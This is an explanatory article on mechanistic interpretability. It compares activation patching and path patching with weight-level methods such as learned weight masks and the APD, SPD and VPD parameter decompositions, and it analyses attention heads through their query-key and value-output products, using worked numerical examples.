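# What weight-level localisation can show that activation patching cannot

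## What do activation patching and weight-level localisation each measure?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal parts of neural networks produce their outputs. Much of this work is localisation, which *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) defines as finding which parts of a network matter for a chosen behaviour, leaving aside what those parts compute. Researchers usually test a part by changing it and observing the effect on the output. They can change an activation, which is an internal value the network computes on a particular input, or a weight, which is a number set by training and used on every input. Activation patching, the standard method, replaces activations. Weight-level localisation searches for the weights, or the parts of the weight matrices, that a behaviour depends on.

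*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) observes that most progress so far has come from methods that work on activations. The case for studying weights starts from the fact that training changes only the weights, so whatever a network has learned must be stored there.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool that lets non-experts run interpretability experiments. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

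Each layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention block moves information only from earlier token positions to later ones. It consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights. The MLP processes each position separately and is made of neurons. In the simplest case, a neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

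Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that a layer amounts to two additions, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write as

Z′ = Z + Attn(Norm(Z))

Z_next = Z′ + MLP(Norm(Z′))

where Z holds the vectors that enter the layer and Norm rescales them. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. After the last layer the network converts the total into a score for every token in its vocabulary, a logit, and the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because every head and every neuron adds its own term to a shared sum, a researcher can swap one term and leave its neighbours as they were, although everything in later layers will then receive a different input.

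The residual stream and the outputs of heads and neurons are all activations. The matrices that produce them are weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies a small four-layer language model that has 67 million parameters. A representation is information that a pattern of activations carries, such as which landmark a sentence is about. A mechanism is a part of the computation that turns some representations into others.

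### Replacing an activation

The standard measure of an activation's importance, the indirect effect, comes from causal mediation analysis. This is a statistical framework for dividing up the influence of a cause on an outcome according to the intermediate variables, or mediators, through which it passes. In a neural network the cause is the input and the outcome is the output, and any activation in between can be a mediator. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field, define the indirect effect of a mediator V as

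IE = m(V = v | X = x) − m(do(V = v′) | X = x)

Here x is the input, v is V's normal value on x, v′ is the replacement, m is some metric of the output, and "do" marks a value set by the experimenter. The indirect effect is the metric on a normal run minus the metric with one internal value replaced. If the probability of the right answer is 0.9 on the normal run and 0.2 after the replacement, the indirect effect is 0.7. Some researchers subtract in the opposite order, which flips the sign. Vig and colleagues popularised the approach for language models in 2020, when they scored neurons and attention heads by their effects on the output.

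Activation patching usually takes the replacement value from a second prompt. Lincroft and colleagues describe the experiment as two prompts and three runs:

1. Run the network on a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run it on a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome", and record the metric, for instance the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".
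3. Run the target prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and one token position with the saved one, and record the metric again.

The indirect effect is the metric from the second run minus the metric from the third. If the third run shifts towards "Paris", the replaced activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. In one demonstration, Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" into the Colosseum prompt, and the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". Researchers repeat the third run for many layers, positions and components. They rarely replace a whole layer, because all the information in the network has to pass through it. Mueller and colleagues point out that such a patch gives the same output as feeding in the other prompt.

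The result of a patching experiment depends heavily on how the prompts differ. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) pair the Colosseum prompt with different prompts. A prompt about the Louvre identifies activations related to the landmark. The same sentence in Italian identifies activations related to the language, and may miss those involved in factual recall. Patching does not detect what the two prompts have in common, so a patch between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden will miss a component that does the same job for any political leader. Heimersheim and Nanda state explicitly that a patching result supports claims only about the prompts in the experiment.

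The result of activation patching also depends on the direction of the copy. In an invented example, a circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The second prompt consists of random English words. Copying activations from the random prompt into the Nobel prompt breaks the answer if the copy overwrites any one of the head's output, the neuron's output or the vectors of the two words, so the test marks all of them as necessary. When activations are copied from the Nobel prompt into the random one, restoring the head's output alone has no effect, because the vector for "Peace" is still missing. Only restoring the neuron's output brings "Prize" back, because its saved value already contains the result of everything upstream. A large effect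 in this direction therefore locates a point where the decisive information is present, which may be some distance from where the network computed it.

Ordinary activation patching lets the change spread to every later component. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, restricts activation patching to the route from one component to another. Suppose head A and a later head B both influence the output, and B takes A's output as input. B might pass A's signal on, or A might act on the output directly while B only strengthens or weakens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda note that these two arrangements look identical when a researcher patches whole components, but that patching the direct route from A to the output distinguishes them.

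Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the idea to any set of routes. Take a network with two layer functions, f0 and f1, where each layer adds its result to what came in. Written out in full, the output is

f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

and x occurs four times, once for each route from input to output. To test the route that runs through both layers, a researcher swaps in a different input at the first x only and leaves the other three alone. In larger models the routes run through named components. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* tests whether attention layer 10 acts through the MLP of the same layer by patching two routes together, one from that MLP straight to the logits and one that passes through the MLP of layer 11 on the way; *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) builds its whole account of how the model picks a later year from tests of this type. However narrow the route,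 the researcher is still moving values from one run to another, and the weights stay as training left them.

### Changing a weight

Write the network as f(x; θ), where θ stands for all its weights. Activation patching keeps θ and interferes with a single run. A weight intervention replaces θ with an altered set θ′, and the result is a different function, f(x; θ′), which a researcher can run on any input without a second prompt. Its effect on an input x has the same form as before, a normal run minus an altered one:

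m(f(x; θ)) − m(f(x; θ′))

The simplest alteration is to set one weight to zero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) do this for one MLP weight at a time in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They run the original and altered networks over the same text and compare their next-token predictions at every position using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The weight matters most at the positions with the largest divergence. They measure its overall importance by the change in cross-entropy, the standard measure of prediction error, across the whole text. They don't choose a behaviour in advance because the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each.

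A new value for a weight can also come from another network. Sun and colleagues copy the weights of one head or one neuron from an instruction-tuned model into a base model with the same architecture, hold the input fixed, and measure how much of the tuned model's internal state reappears. Zeroing a weight tests whether it is necessary, while a transplant tests whether the new weights are enough to bring something back. These tests correspond to the two directions of activation patching. On a task where the model must answer in capital letters, Sun and colleagues ran both methods with the same measure of success and found limited overlap between the top-ranked components.

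A single weight or head is often the wrong size of unit, so other methods look for sets of weights. Some use a weight mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks which weights to remove and which to keep. Others use parameter decomposition, which writes the weights as a sum of parts, only a few of which are needed on any one input.

A network with one neuron is enough to show the two kinds of intervention coming apart. Let

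h = ReLU(2·x1 + 3·x2) and y = h

and treat the inputs (1,0) and (0,1) as two tasks. The outputs are 2 and 3. For the activation patch, take the replacement value of h from the input (0,0), where h is 0.

| Intervention | Output on (1,0) | Output on (0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 |
| Replace h with its value on (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| Set the weight 2 to zero | 0 | 3 |
| Set the weight 3 to zero | 2 | 0 |

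The patch destroys both outputs, with indirect effects of 2 and 3, and so correctly implicates h in both tasks, since both pass through it. Zeroing the weight 2 destroys the first output and leaves the second unchanged. The two tasks share an activation, and a patch on h cannot show that they use separate weights. The altered network can also be run on inputs that belong to neither task. On (1,1) the output drops from 5 to 3. On (−1,1) it rises from 1 to 3, because the zeroed weight had been lowering the output.

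The example makes weight-level localisation look slightly better than it is. Path patching the route from x1 to h, again with values from (0,0), would give outputs of 0 and 3, the same as zeroing the weight of 2. With values from (1,1), the same path patch would leave the first output at 2 and raise the second to 5, so the agreement depends on the baseline, the value that replaces whatever the researcher removes. Some weights are also no more specific than an activation. Zeroing the network's third weight, the 1 that links h to y, wipes out both tasks, just as the activation patch does.

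### Mediators and weights

Causal mediation analysis fits activation patching more obviously than it fits weight interventions. A mediator sits between input and output and changes when the input changes, but a weight stays the same whatever the input. In a causal graph, where each node is a variable and each arrow an influence, a patch sets the value of a node, and a weight intervention changes the rule that computes a node's value from the nodes before it. We can draw the weight 2 as an extra node with an arrow into h, and removing it then has a causal effect on y. But no arrow runs from the input to the weight, so this is not an indirect effect of the input. An activation patch measures how much of the difference between two inputs reaches the output through a particular value, while a weight intervention measures how much the output on a given input depends on a particular piece of the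 function.

Mueller and colleagues' survey sorts interpretability research by the mediator it uses. The main categories are whole layers and their blocks, neurons and attention heads, and directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. Coarse mediators such as layers are few and easy to search but hard to interpret. Directions often match recognisable concepts, but the search space is infinite and the search may find structure the model does not use. The survey covers weights only briefly, in a footnote that defines the field, a passage on how Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams inspected every weight of a small network in 1986, and a mention of a method that clusters parameters. However, Mueller and colleagues recommend looking for new mediators, including regions that cross several layers, and advocates of weight-level methods say these methods can already describe such regions.

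That is one of three advantages they claim. Weights do not change with the input, so a finding about a weight concerns a fixed object. A set of weights can also describe a mechanism that spans several layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) flattens all of a network's weights into one vector and treats mechanisms as vectors in the same space, so a single mechanism can span neurons, heads and layers. Weights also separate a mechanism from the representations it acts on. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), the weights "perform the actual computation" and the units can be mere "wires" that transmit information, so two computations may share a unit but use different weights. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly think the field has uncovered a good deal about representations but little about how parameters compute on them. Working with weights also has two drawbacks. A weight's measured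 importance depends on the inputs used to measure it, and different weights can produce the same function. In the example, doubling the 2 and the 3 and halving the weight from h to y leaves every output the same.

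## How are the weights behind a behaviour found?

Some weights may matter only in combination, and a network with millions of weights has far too many combinations to test by zeroing each one. Researchers therefore search with gradient descent, keeping the network's own weights fixed. To learn a weight mask, they choose a task and train a probability of keeping each weight. Parameter decomposition divides up the whole network at once, so it doesn't need a chosen task.

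### Learning a mask

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber developed their mask method in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*. They start from a trained network and a target task, usually a subset of the training data, such as the addition problems from a network that learned both addition and multiplication. The network can already do such a task, so the mask only has to select weights. The procedure has five steps:

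1. Freeze all the weights.
2. Attach a trainable number l, also known as a logit, to each weight. The sigmoid function σ(l) = 1/(1 + e^(−l)) turns it into the probability of keeping that weight. Every logit starts at about 2.2, which gives a probability of 0.9.
3. Draw a random mask of zeros and ones from these probabilities, multiply each weight by its entry, and run the masked network on the target task.
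4. Adjust the logits to reduce the error on the task plus a penalty, which is a constant α times the sum of all the logits.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times (20,000 in the arithmetic experiments), then keep every weight whose probability is above 0.5 and remove the rest.

The penalty pushes every logit down at the same rate. If the task depends on a weight, removing that weight raises the error, which pushes its logit back up.

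Step 4 runs into a technical problem. Gradient descent relies on knowing how a small change in a logit would change the error, but a mask entry is either 0 or 1, and a small change in the logit usually leaves it where it was. Csordás and colleagues therefore draw a soft entry s, between 0 and 1, from a distribution known as the Gumbel-sigmoid:

s = σ((l − log(log U1 / log U2)) / τ)

U1 and U2 are random numbers between 0 and 1, and τ is a constant called the temperature. Rounding s gives the mask entry b. With l = 2.2 and τ = 1, draws of 0.5 and 0.5 give s = 0.9, so the weight is kept. Draws of 0.01 and 0.9 give s = 0.17, so the weight is removed.

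Rounding would block the gradient again, so they add a straight-through estimator:

b = [round(s) − s]_stop + s

The training software treats any quantity labelled "stop" as a constant. When the network runs, the two copies of s cancel and b is exactly 0 or 1. When the software computes gradients, it treats only the last s as a variable, so the logit gets the gradient of the soft entry. This gradient is approximate, but its errors do not build up from layer to layer, because the mask acts directly on the weights and each gradient path passes through at most one estimator.

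The formula also keeps each weight with the intended probability. The soft entry exceeds 0.5 when U1 is greater than U2 raised to the power e^l. Over random draws of both numbers, this happens with probability 1 − 1/(e^l + 1), which equals σ(l). For l = 2.2, e^l is about 9 and the probability is about 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. The temperature does not affect this probability and only rescales the gradient, so Csordás and colleagues leave it at 1.

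### Why the mask must be binary

Fractional mask entries would avoid the trouble with gradients, but they rescale weights, and a network with rescaled weights can compute something that the original network does not. In the earlier one-neuron example, h = ReLU(2·x1 + 3·x2), a mask entry of 2/3 on the second weight produces a neuron that doubles the sum of its inputs. A binary mask could not do this, because it can only keep or drop each term. With the fractional mask, a researcher who had picked "double the sum" as the target task would get a perfect score and wrongly conclude that the trained network contained a module for it.

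This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues trained binary masks on networks with random, untrained weights and still got non-trivial performance, which must have come from the masks. Csordás and colleagues checked whether their own masks were doing the same. They masked roughly half of a network's weights, in either the early or the late layers, and left the rest intact. If masking had created a new algorithm, the masked layers should no longer have worked with the intact ones. In almost every case, accuracy fell only a little. The exception was a very large network on an arithmetic task, with its early layers masked. Csordás and colleagues suspect that this network had combined several redundant pathways and that the mask had cut some of them in half. A smaller network on the same task did not have the problem.

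Redundancy makes masks harder to interpret. If either of two groups of weights can perform the task, the mask needs only one of them, and repeated runs may pick different ones. To see how often this happens, Csordás and colleagues trained ten image classifiers and, in each, trained the mask twice for each of ten random pairs of image classes. On average, 93% of the weights that appeared in either mask appeared in both, so these masks were stable. In a language task, however, the vectors representing the input words were so large that there were many interchangeable routes into the network, and none of the weights along them ended up with a high probability. The final threshold then deleted the whole input layer. Csordás and colleagues solved this by shrinking the word vectors to 16 numbers.

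The result also depends on α, the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is too weak, the mask keeps unneeded weights and different tasks appear to share more weights than they do, while too strong a penalty removes weights the task needs. Researchers can set α by first training a mask on the network's full original task, raising α until accuracy starts to drop, and then lowering it until the masked network recovers, for example, 95% of its original accuracy.

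### Inverted masks

A trained mask identifies weights that are enough for a task, but it does not show whether other tasks need them too. To test that, Csordás and colleagues invert the mask, removing the weights it kept and restoring the ones it removed. If task A has weights of its own, inverting its mask should make the network fail at A but still do task B. This is roughly what happened in networks trained to add two separate pairs of numbers.

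The test works only when the two tasks share no weights, as Csordás and colleagues acknowledge. In the one-neuron network, the mask for the input (1,0) keeps the weight of 2 and the output weight, and removes the weight of 3. The inverted mask restores the weight of 3 but removes the output weight, so the output on (0,1) is 0 instead of 3. Both tasks fail, even though the weight of 2 serves only one of them. A variant of the test avoids this problem by inverting the mask only in the hidden layers. The input and output layers keep a mask trained on both tasks together.

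Researchers can also measure how much two masks overlap. Csordás and colleagues divide the number of shared weights either by the number in at least one mask or by the size of the smaller mask. Dividing by the smaller mask gives 1 whenever one task's weights are a subset of the other's. They put more trust in the loss of accuracy after removal, because it is unclear how much overlap to expect and the overlap changes with the size of the network.

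### From masks to parameter decomposition

A mask treats each weight as a unit and selects the same weights for a whole set of inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues see both as limitations, because a mechanism may be a pattern across many weights that also serve other mechanisms, and different inputs within one task may use different mechanisms. They also doubt that the masked network works the way the original does. If the discarded weights were really irrelevant, removing only half of them, or halving the value of each, should not affect the output either, but a learned mask does not have to meet this condition.

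In symbols, a parameter decomposition is

θ = P1 + P2 + … + PC

Each part P has as many entries as θ, although most of them may be zero. A single weight can be divided among several parts, so a weight of 5 might be 3 in one part and 2 in another.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the approach in January 2025 with attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD trains the parts to satisfy three conditions. They should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any input, and each should be simple, meaning that it spans few directions and few layers. For every batch of inputs, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output. It then adds together the parts with the highest estimates and trains the resulting network to match the original. APD recovered the already known mechanisms of three toy networks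 with small errors.

APD needed too much memory to scale much further. Every part took up as much memory as the whole network, so splitting 28 million weights into 10,000 parts would need 280 billion numbers. The researcher also had to specify in advance how many parts an input should use, which nobody knows for a real model, and a wrong guess spoiled the result. APD also relied on gradients, which are often poor estimates of what would happen if a part were removed.

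*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addressed all three problems. Its method, SPD, replaces the full-sized parts with subcomponents, small pieces that each belong to a single weight matrix. SPD trains a small network for each subcomponent to predict how far that subcomponent can be removed on a given input, instead of fixing the number of active parts and ranking them by gradient. It tests the predictions by removing subcomponents by random amounts. SPD found the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones on which APD had failed. Using subcomponents saves memory, but a mechanism that spans several matrices now has to be put together afterwards by grouping them.

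### Rank-one subcomponents and the remainder

The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), is the first in this line to decompose a whole language model. Like SPD, it approximates each weight matrix W by a sum of rank-one matrices:

W ≈ U1·V1ᵀ + U2·V2ᵀ + … + UC·VCᵀ

A subcomponent is a matrix U·Vᵀ, where U and V are vectors and the entry in row i and column j is the i-th number in U times the j-th number in V. Multiplying it by an activation vector a gives (V·a)U, which is U scaled by how far a points in the direction V. For an MLP matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, storing a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, compared with about 2.4 million for the full matrix.

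Any matrix of rank two or more can be split in this way in infinitely many ways. The 2×2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, is the sum of

(1,0)(1,0)ᵀ and (0,1)(0,1)ᵀ

but also of

½(1,1)(1,1)ᵀ and ½(1,−1)(1,−1)ᵀ

Suppose the inputs always lie along one of the two axes, such as (5,0) or (0,3). Each input then needs only one piece of the first split, but both pieces of the second. VPD's training favours the first split for that reason, so the choice of split depends on the inputs as well as the matrix.

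VPD also allows more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. Networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions (superposition), so a decomposition limited to 768 subcomponents could not give each feature its own.

The subcomponents never add up to the original matrix perfectly. VPD puts the difference in a remainder, Δ, which restores the exact total:

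Δ = W − (U1·V1ᵀ + … + UC·VCᵀ)

The remainder is not limited to rank one, so it could hide a good deal of computation. To prevent this, Bushnaq and colleagues penalise its size and define it as unneeded on every input, so the network has to work without it.

### Causal importance

VPD estimates a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, for every subcomponent at every token position. A value of 0 means that removing all or part of the subcomponent should not change the model's output, while a value of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay as it is.

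Measuring these values directly is infeasible because it would take a separate run for every combination of removals, so a second neural network, the causal importance function, predicts them. SPD gave each subcomponent its own small network, which received only the number V·a. VPD has one large transformer that receives the inputs to all the decomposed matrices at once and returns the importance of every subcomponent. It can also use tokens later in the text, which the language model cannot. With the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues report, it comes to about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the language model.

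If the training allowed it, a network of that size could do much of the computation itself through its choice of which subcomponents to switch on. Suppose a matrix returns any vector in a plane unchanged. A decomposition that reflects the matrix's structure needs two subcomponents. A misleading one could contain hundreds, each for a slightly different direction, and rely on the importance function to switch on the one that fits the current input. It would appear simpler, with one active subcomponent instead of two, but its subcomponents would not correspond to anything in the original network. In the extreme case, which Bushnaq and colleagues call a giant lookup table, the decomposition could hold a separate subcomponent for every training example, plus one that is never used, so that they all still sum to the original weights.

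VPD guards against this by never using the importance values themselves as the mask in training. It draws each mask value m from the range between g and 1:

m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, m has to be 1. If g is 0.4, m lies between 0.4 and 1, and if g is 0 it can be anything. The masked matrix is

W′ = m1·U1·V1ᵀ + m2·U2·V2ᵀ + … + mC·UC·VCᵀ

plus the remainder with a mask value of its own. The masks differ from one token position to the next, so in effect the model runs with different weights at each position. Its output should still match the original for any choice of r. The dishonest decomposition fails this test, because many of the supposedly unneeded pieces come partly back on and push the output off course.

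The test also detects subcomponents that cancel each other out. Suppose one subcomponent raises a word's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing either one alone shifts the score by 5, so VPD has to count both as important. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a method that only removed them together could label both unneeded.

### Random and adversarial ablation

Ablation means removing part of a network to see what changes. VPD chooses its ablations in two ways. One is stochastic ablation, which draws a new random value for each r at every training step and masks a random subset of the matrices, leaving the others whole. This tests typical ablations, but the most damaging combinations are rare, and random draws may never include them. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition with random masks only, they could find ablations that did far more damage than the random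 ones.

In adversarial ablation, an optimiser adjusts the values of r to change the model's output as much as possible. The subcomponents and importance values are then trained against the masks it finds. The optimiser can only weaken subcomponents with an importance below 1, so any damage it does to the output indicates an error in the importance estimates.

Full robustness to such an adversary is too strict a requirement. In a network with superposition, the circuits that an input does not use still add a little noise, most of which cancels. An adversary could remove the unused circuits whose noise is negative and keep those whose noise is positive, and the total might overwhelm the output even though no single circuit matters. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore limit how closely the adversary can tailor its masks to an input. In training, the adversary carries its values of r over from batch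 to batch and updates them three times per step. In evaluation, it starts afresh for each batch but must use the same values for every text in the batch. It can still break the finished decomposition if it gets enough steps.

### The five losses

Training minimises the weighted sum of five losses.

| Loss | Weight in the total | What it measures | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | 0.5 | Change in output under random masks | Unneeded subcomponents can go without harm in typical combinations |
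| Adversarial reconstruction | 0.5 | Change in output under the most harmful masks found | The same for the worst combinations |
| Importance minimality | 0.0002 | Total importance at each position | Each input needs few subcomponents |
| Frequency minimality | 0.0001 | Total importance, with a surcharge for subcomponents in frequent use | Each subcomponent does one simple job |
| Remainder penalty | 10,000,000 | Mean squared size of the remainder | The subcomponents add up to the original weights |

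The loss weights differ so much because the losses are on very different scales. Both reconstruction losses use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's predictions and the masked model's.

Importance minimality adds up g^p over all subcomponents, and p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. Starting with a large p makes the early optimisation easier, and lowering it brings the sum closer to a count of the subcomponents with an importance above zero.

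Frequency minimality discourages a single rank-one subcomponent from doing two unrelated jobs on different inputs, which can sometimes happen. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some of their decompositions. Importance minimality doesn't prevent it, because one subcomponent that matters at eight positions gets the same penalty as two that matter at four positions each. The frequency loss adds up each subcomponent's importance over a batch to get a total s, then applies a penalty of s·log2(1 + s). The single subcomponent's penalty is now 8·log2(9), about 25, while the two separate ones have a combined penalty of 2·4·log2(5), about 19. Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula largely by trial and error, and say they are not confident it is the best choice.

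### What VPD found in a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They used VPD to decompose the six weight matrices in each layer, about 28 million parameters in total. They did not decompose the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into vectors and back.

VPD had room for 38,912 subcomponents. After training, 9,972 were still alive, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. At a typical token position, about 205 of these (2.1%) had an importance above zero. That is an average of between eight and nine per matrix, where the matrices can have a rank of up to 768. The second layer had only 848 live subcomponents and used 19 at a time, while the last had 3,472 and used 92.

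Bushnaq and colleagues tested how much of the model's ability these subcomponents capture by leaving out the remainder and measuring the cross-entropy loss on held-out text. They also report the share of pretraining compute recovered, which is the fraction of its pretraining compute the original model had used when it first reached the same loss.

| Masks | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
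| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks between g and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| On if g is above 0, otherwise off | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| On if g is above 0.1, otherwise off | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importance values used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| On if g is above 0.5, otherwise off | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The loss of 2.72 shows that the subcomponents together reproduce the original weights well, but it does not show whether a few of them are enough for each input. Random masks test that only in part, because they leave a subcomponent with zero importance half on, on average. With only the 205 subcomponents on, the loss is 2.94. An increase of 0.23 means that the model gives the correct next token about a fifth less probability than before, taking the geometric mean. Its predictions are about as good as they were 12% of the way through training. Late in training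 the loss falls very slowly, so an increase of only 0.01 is equivalent to losing 18% of the compute.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that training directly on the on-or-off masks would have made the loss almost perfect, but the decomposition could have achieved this in ways that random and adversarial masks are meant to prevent. They know of only one other result to compare with theirs, which used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Replacing one layer's activations in GPT-4 with the autoencoder's output recovered 10% of the compute. VPD recovered 8% to 27% while covering all the layers, though of a far smaller model, and the measure also depends on how efficiently each model was trained.

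### Comparison with transcoders

The closest alternatives to VPD are transcoders, which are activation-based. A transcoder is a wide network that learns to imitate an MLP while using only a few of its own internal units, or latents, at a time. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP, while each latent in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of several MLPs. Unlike VPD's subcomponents, a transcoder's weights do not come from the original network.

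Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs in their model with each method's version and measured the increase in loss. VPD increased the loss less than both kinds of transcoder at the same sparsity, whether they measured sparsity by active units per matrix, active units per MLP or active parameters.

But the comparison favoured VPD because it had been trained to reproduce the model's final output, whereas the transcoders had been trained in the standard way, to reproduce the activations at each layer. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained new transcoders on the final output as well, in three settings. With clean inputs, every transcoder receives the original model's activations. With propagated errors, each transcoder receives the output of the transcoders in earlier layers, including their errors. The single-layer setting replaces one MLP at a time.

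| Method | Increase in loss in the setting used for training | Increase in loss in a different setting |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with propagated errors |
| Per-layer transcoders, propagated errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with clean inputs |
| Per-layer transcoders, single layer | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four in place |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 in all three | |

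VPD's clear lead disappears once the objectives match, and the best transcoders beat it in their own settings. Its remaining advantage is stability across the three settings. A faithful copy of an MLP should work about equally well in all of them, so the transcoders' sharp drops suggest that they had partly learned to compensate for one another's errors. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute VPD's slightly higher loss to its not compensating in this way. However, some of VPD's stability may come from its training, which masks random subsets of matrices and so covers situations like all three settings, while each transcoder trained in only one. A transcoder trained on a mixture might close part of the gap.

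The methods also respond differently to extra capacity. A transcoder given more latents tends to split a broad one into several narrow ones, a problem known as feature splitting. In these experiments, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents, counting those active at least once in a million tokens, whether its capacity was half or four times the original. This is good evidence that the number of subcomponents VPD uses reflects something about the model and not just the capacity it was given.

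A second test of splitting is less convincing. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for units in a small decomposition that had more than one close match in a larger one. Such units made up 57% of the latents in a per-layer transcoder and 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents. But a match required a cosine similarity above 0.5, where 1 means the same direction, and the best matches between VPD runs that differ only in random seed average 0.48 for the U vectors. VPD's subcomponents often have no match above the threshold, so few would have two.

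Bushnaq and colleagues also compared how easy the units are to interpret. They showed a language model several pieces of text that activate the same unit and one that does not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. When they ignored importance values below 0.1, VPD's subcomponents did about as well as transcoders trained in the standard way and better than those trained on the final output.

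## What can weights show without choosing an input?

Changing the prompts, the baseline or the metric in activation patching can change which components look important. For example, patching picks out different activations for the Colosseum prompt depending on which prompt it is paired with. Mueller and colleagues note that the baseline can be a value from another prompt, an average over many prompts or zero. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared several metrics and ways of corrupting a prompt, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found that these choices could lead to different interpretations.

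The metric matters because the effects of patches mostly add up in logits but not in probabilities. Suppose a model is choosing between two words and the right one is 6 logits behind, which gives it a probability of 0.2%. A researcher applies two patches in turn, each adding 3 logits. The first raises the probability to 5% and the second to 50%. The patches are equally strong in logits, but in probabilities the second looks ten times as important. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend including at least one metric that is roughly linear in logits.

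A weight has the same value on every prompt, so researchers can work out some of what a network would do on untried inputs. This could be most useful for behaviours that nobody knows to look for. *Weight Oracles* (2026), which uses language models to interpret the weights of other networks, argues that activation-based methods cannot detect hidden behaviours unless the researcher already knows which inputs to probe.

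### The two products in an attention head

Attention heads are the easiest place to start because most of their arithmetic is linear. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how to analyse a head through two matrix products, one that determines where the head attends and one that determines what it copies from there.

Let a be the vector at the current token position and b the vector at an earlier one. The head multiplies a by its query matrix and b by its key matrix, and the dot product of the results is the attention score:

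score = (W_Q·a)·(W_K·b) = aᵀ(W_Qᵀ·W_K)b

A function called softmax turns the scores for all available positions into shares that add up to 1. If b gets the whole share, the head adds this vector to the residual stream at the current position:

output = (W_O·W_V)b

where W_V and W_O are the value and output matrices. The query-key product, W_Qᵀ·W_K, gives a score for any pair of directions, whether or not they ever occur together in a text. The value-output product, W_O·W_V, gives the result of copying any direction.

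Take a tiny model whose residual stream holds only two numbers. The direction (1,0) represents a verb such as "is", and (0,1) represents the word "it". With a semicolon between rows, the four matrices are

W_Q = (2, 0; 0, 1) and W_K = (0, 3; 1, 0)

W_V = (0, 1; 0, 1) and W_O = (1, −1; 1, 1)

The query-key product is (0, 6; 1, 0), which gives these scores:

| Current word | Score for attending to a verb | Score for attending to "it" |
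|---|---|---|
| Verb | 0 | 6 |
| "it" | 1 | 0 |

The value-output product is (0, 0; 0, 2). It turns (0,1) into (0,2) and (1,0) into (0,0), so the head copies information about "it" at double strength and discards information about verbs. Together, the products describe a head that attends from a verb back to "it" and copies "it" to the verb's position. The copying would be hard to see in the value and output matrices separately, since neither looks like a copying operation.

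The weights fix the attention score for each pair of words, but the share of attention a word gets also depends on the rest of the text. In the text "it is", the position of "is" gives "it" a score of 6 and itself a score of 0. If we leave out the usual rescaling of scores, softmax gives "it" a share of 99.8%, and the head adds almost exactly (0,2). A second "it" in the text would cut the share of each to about half, and without any "it", all the attention would go to the remaining words.

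### Finding out what a direction means

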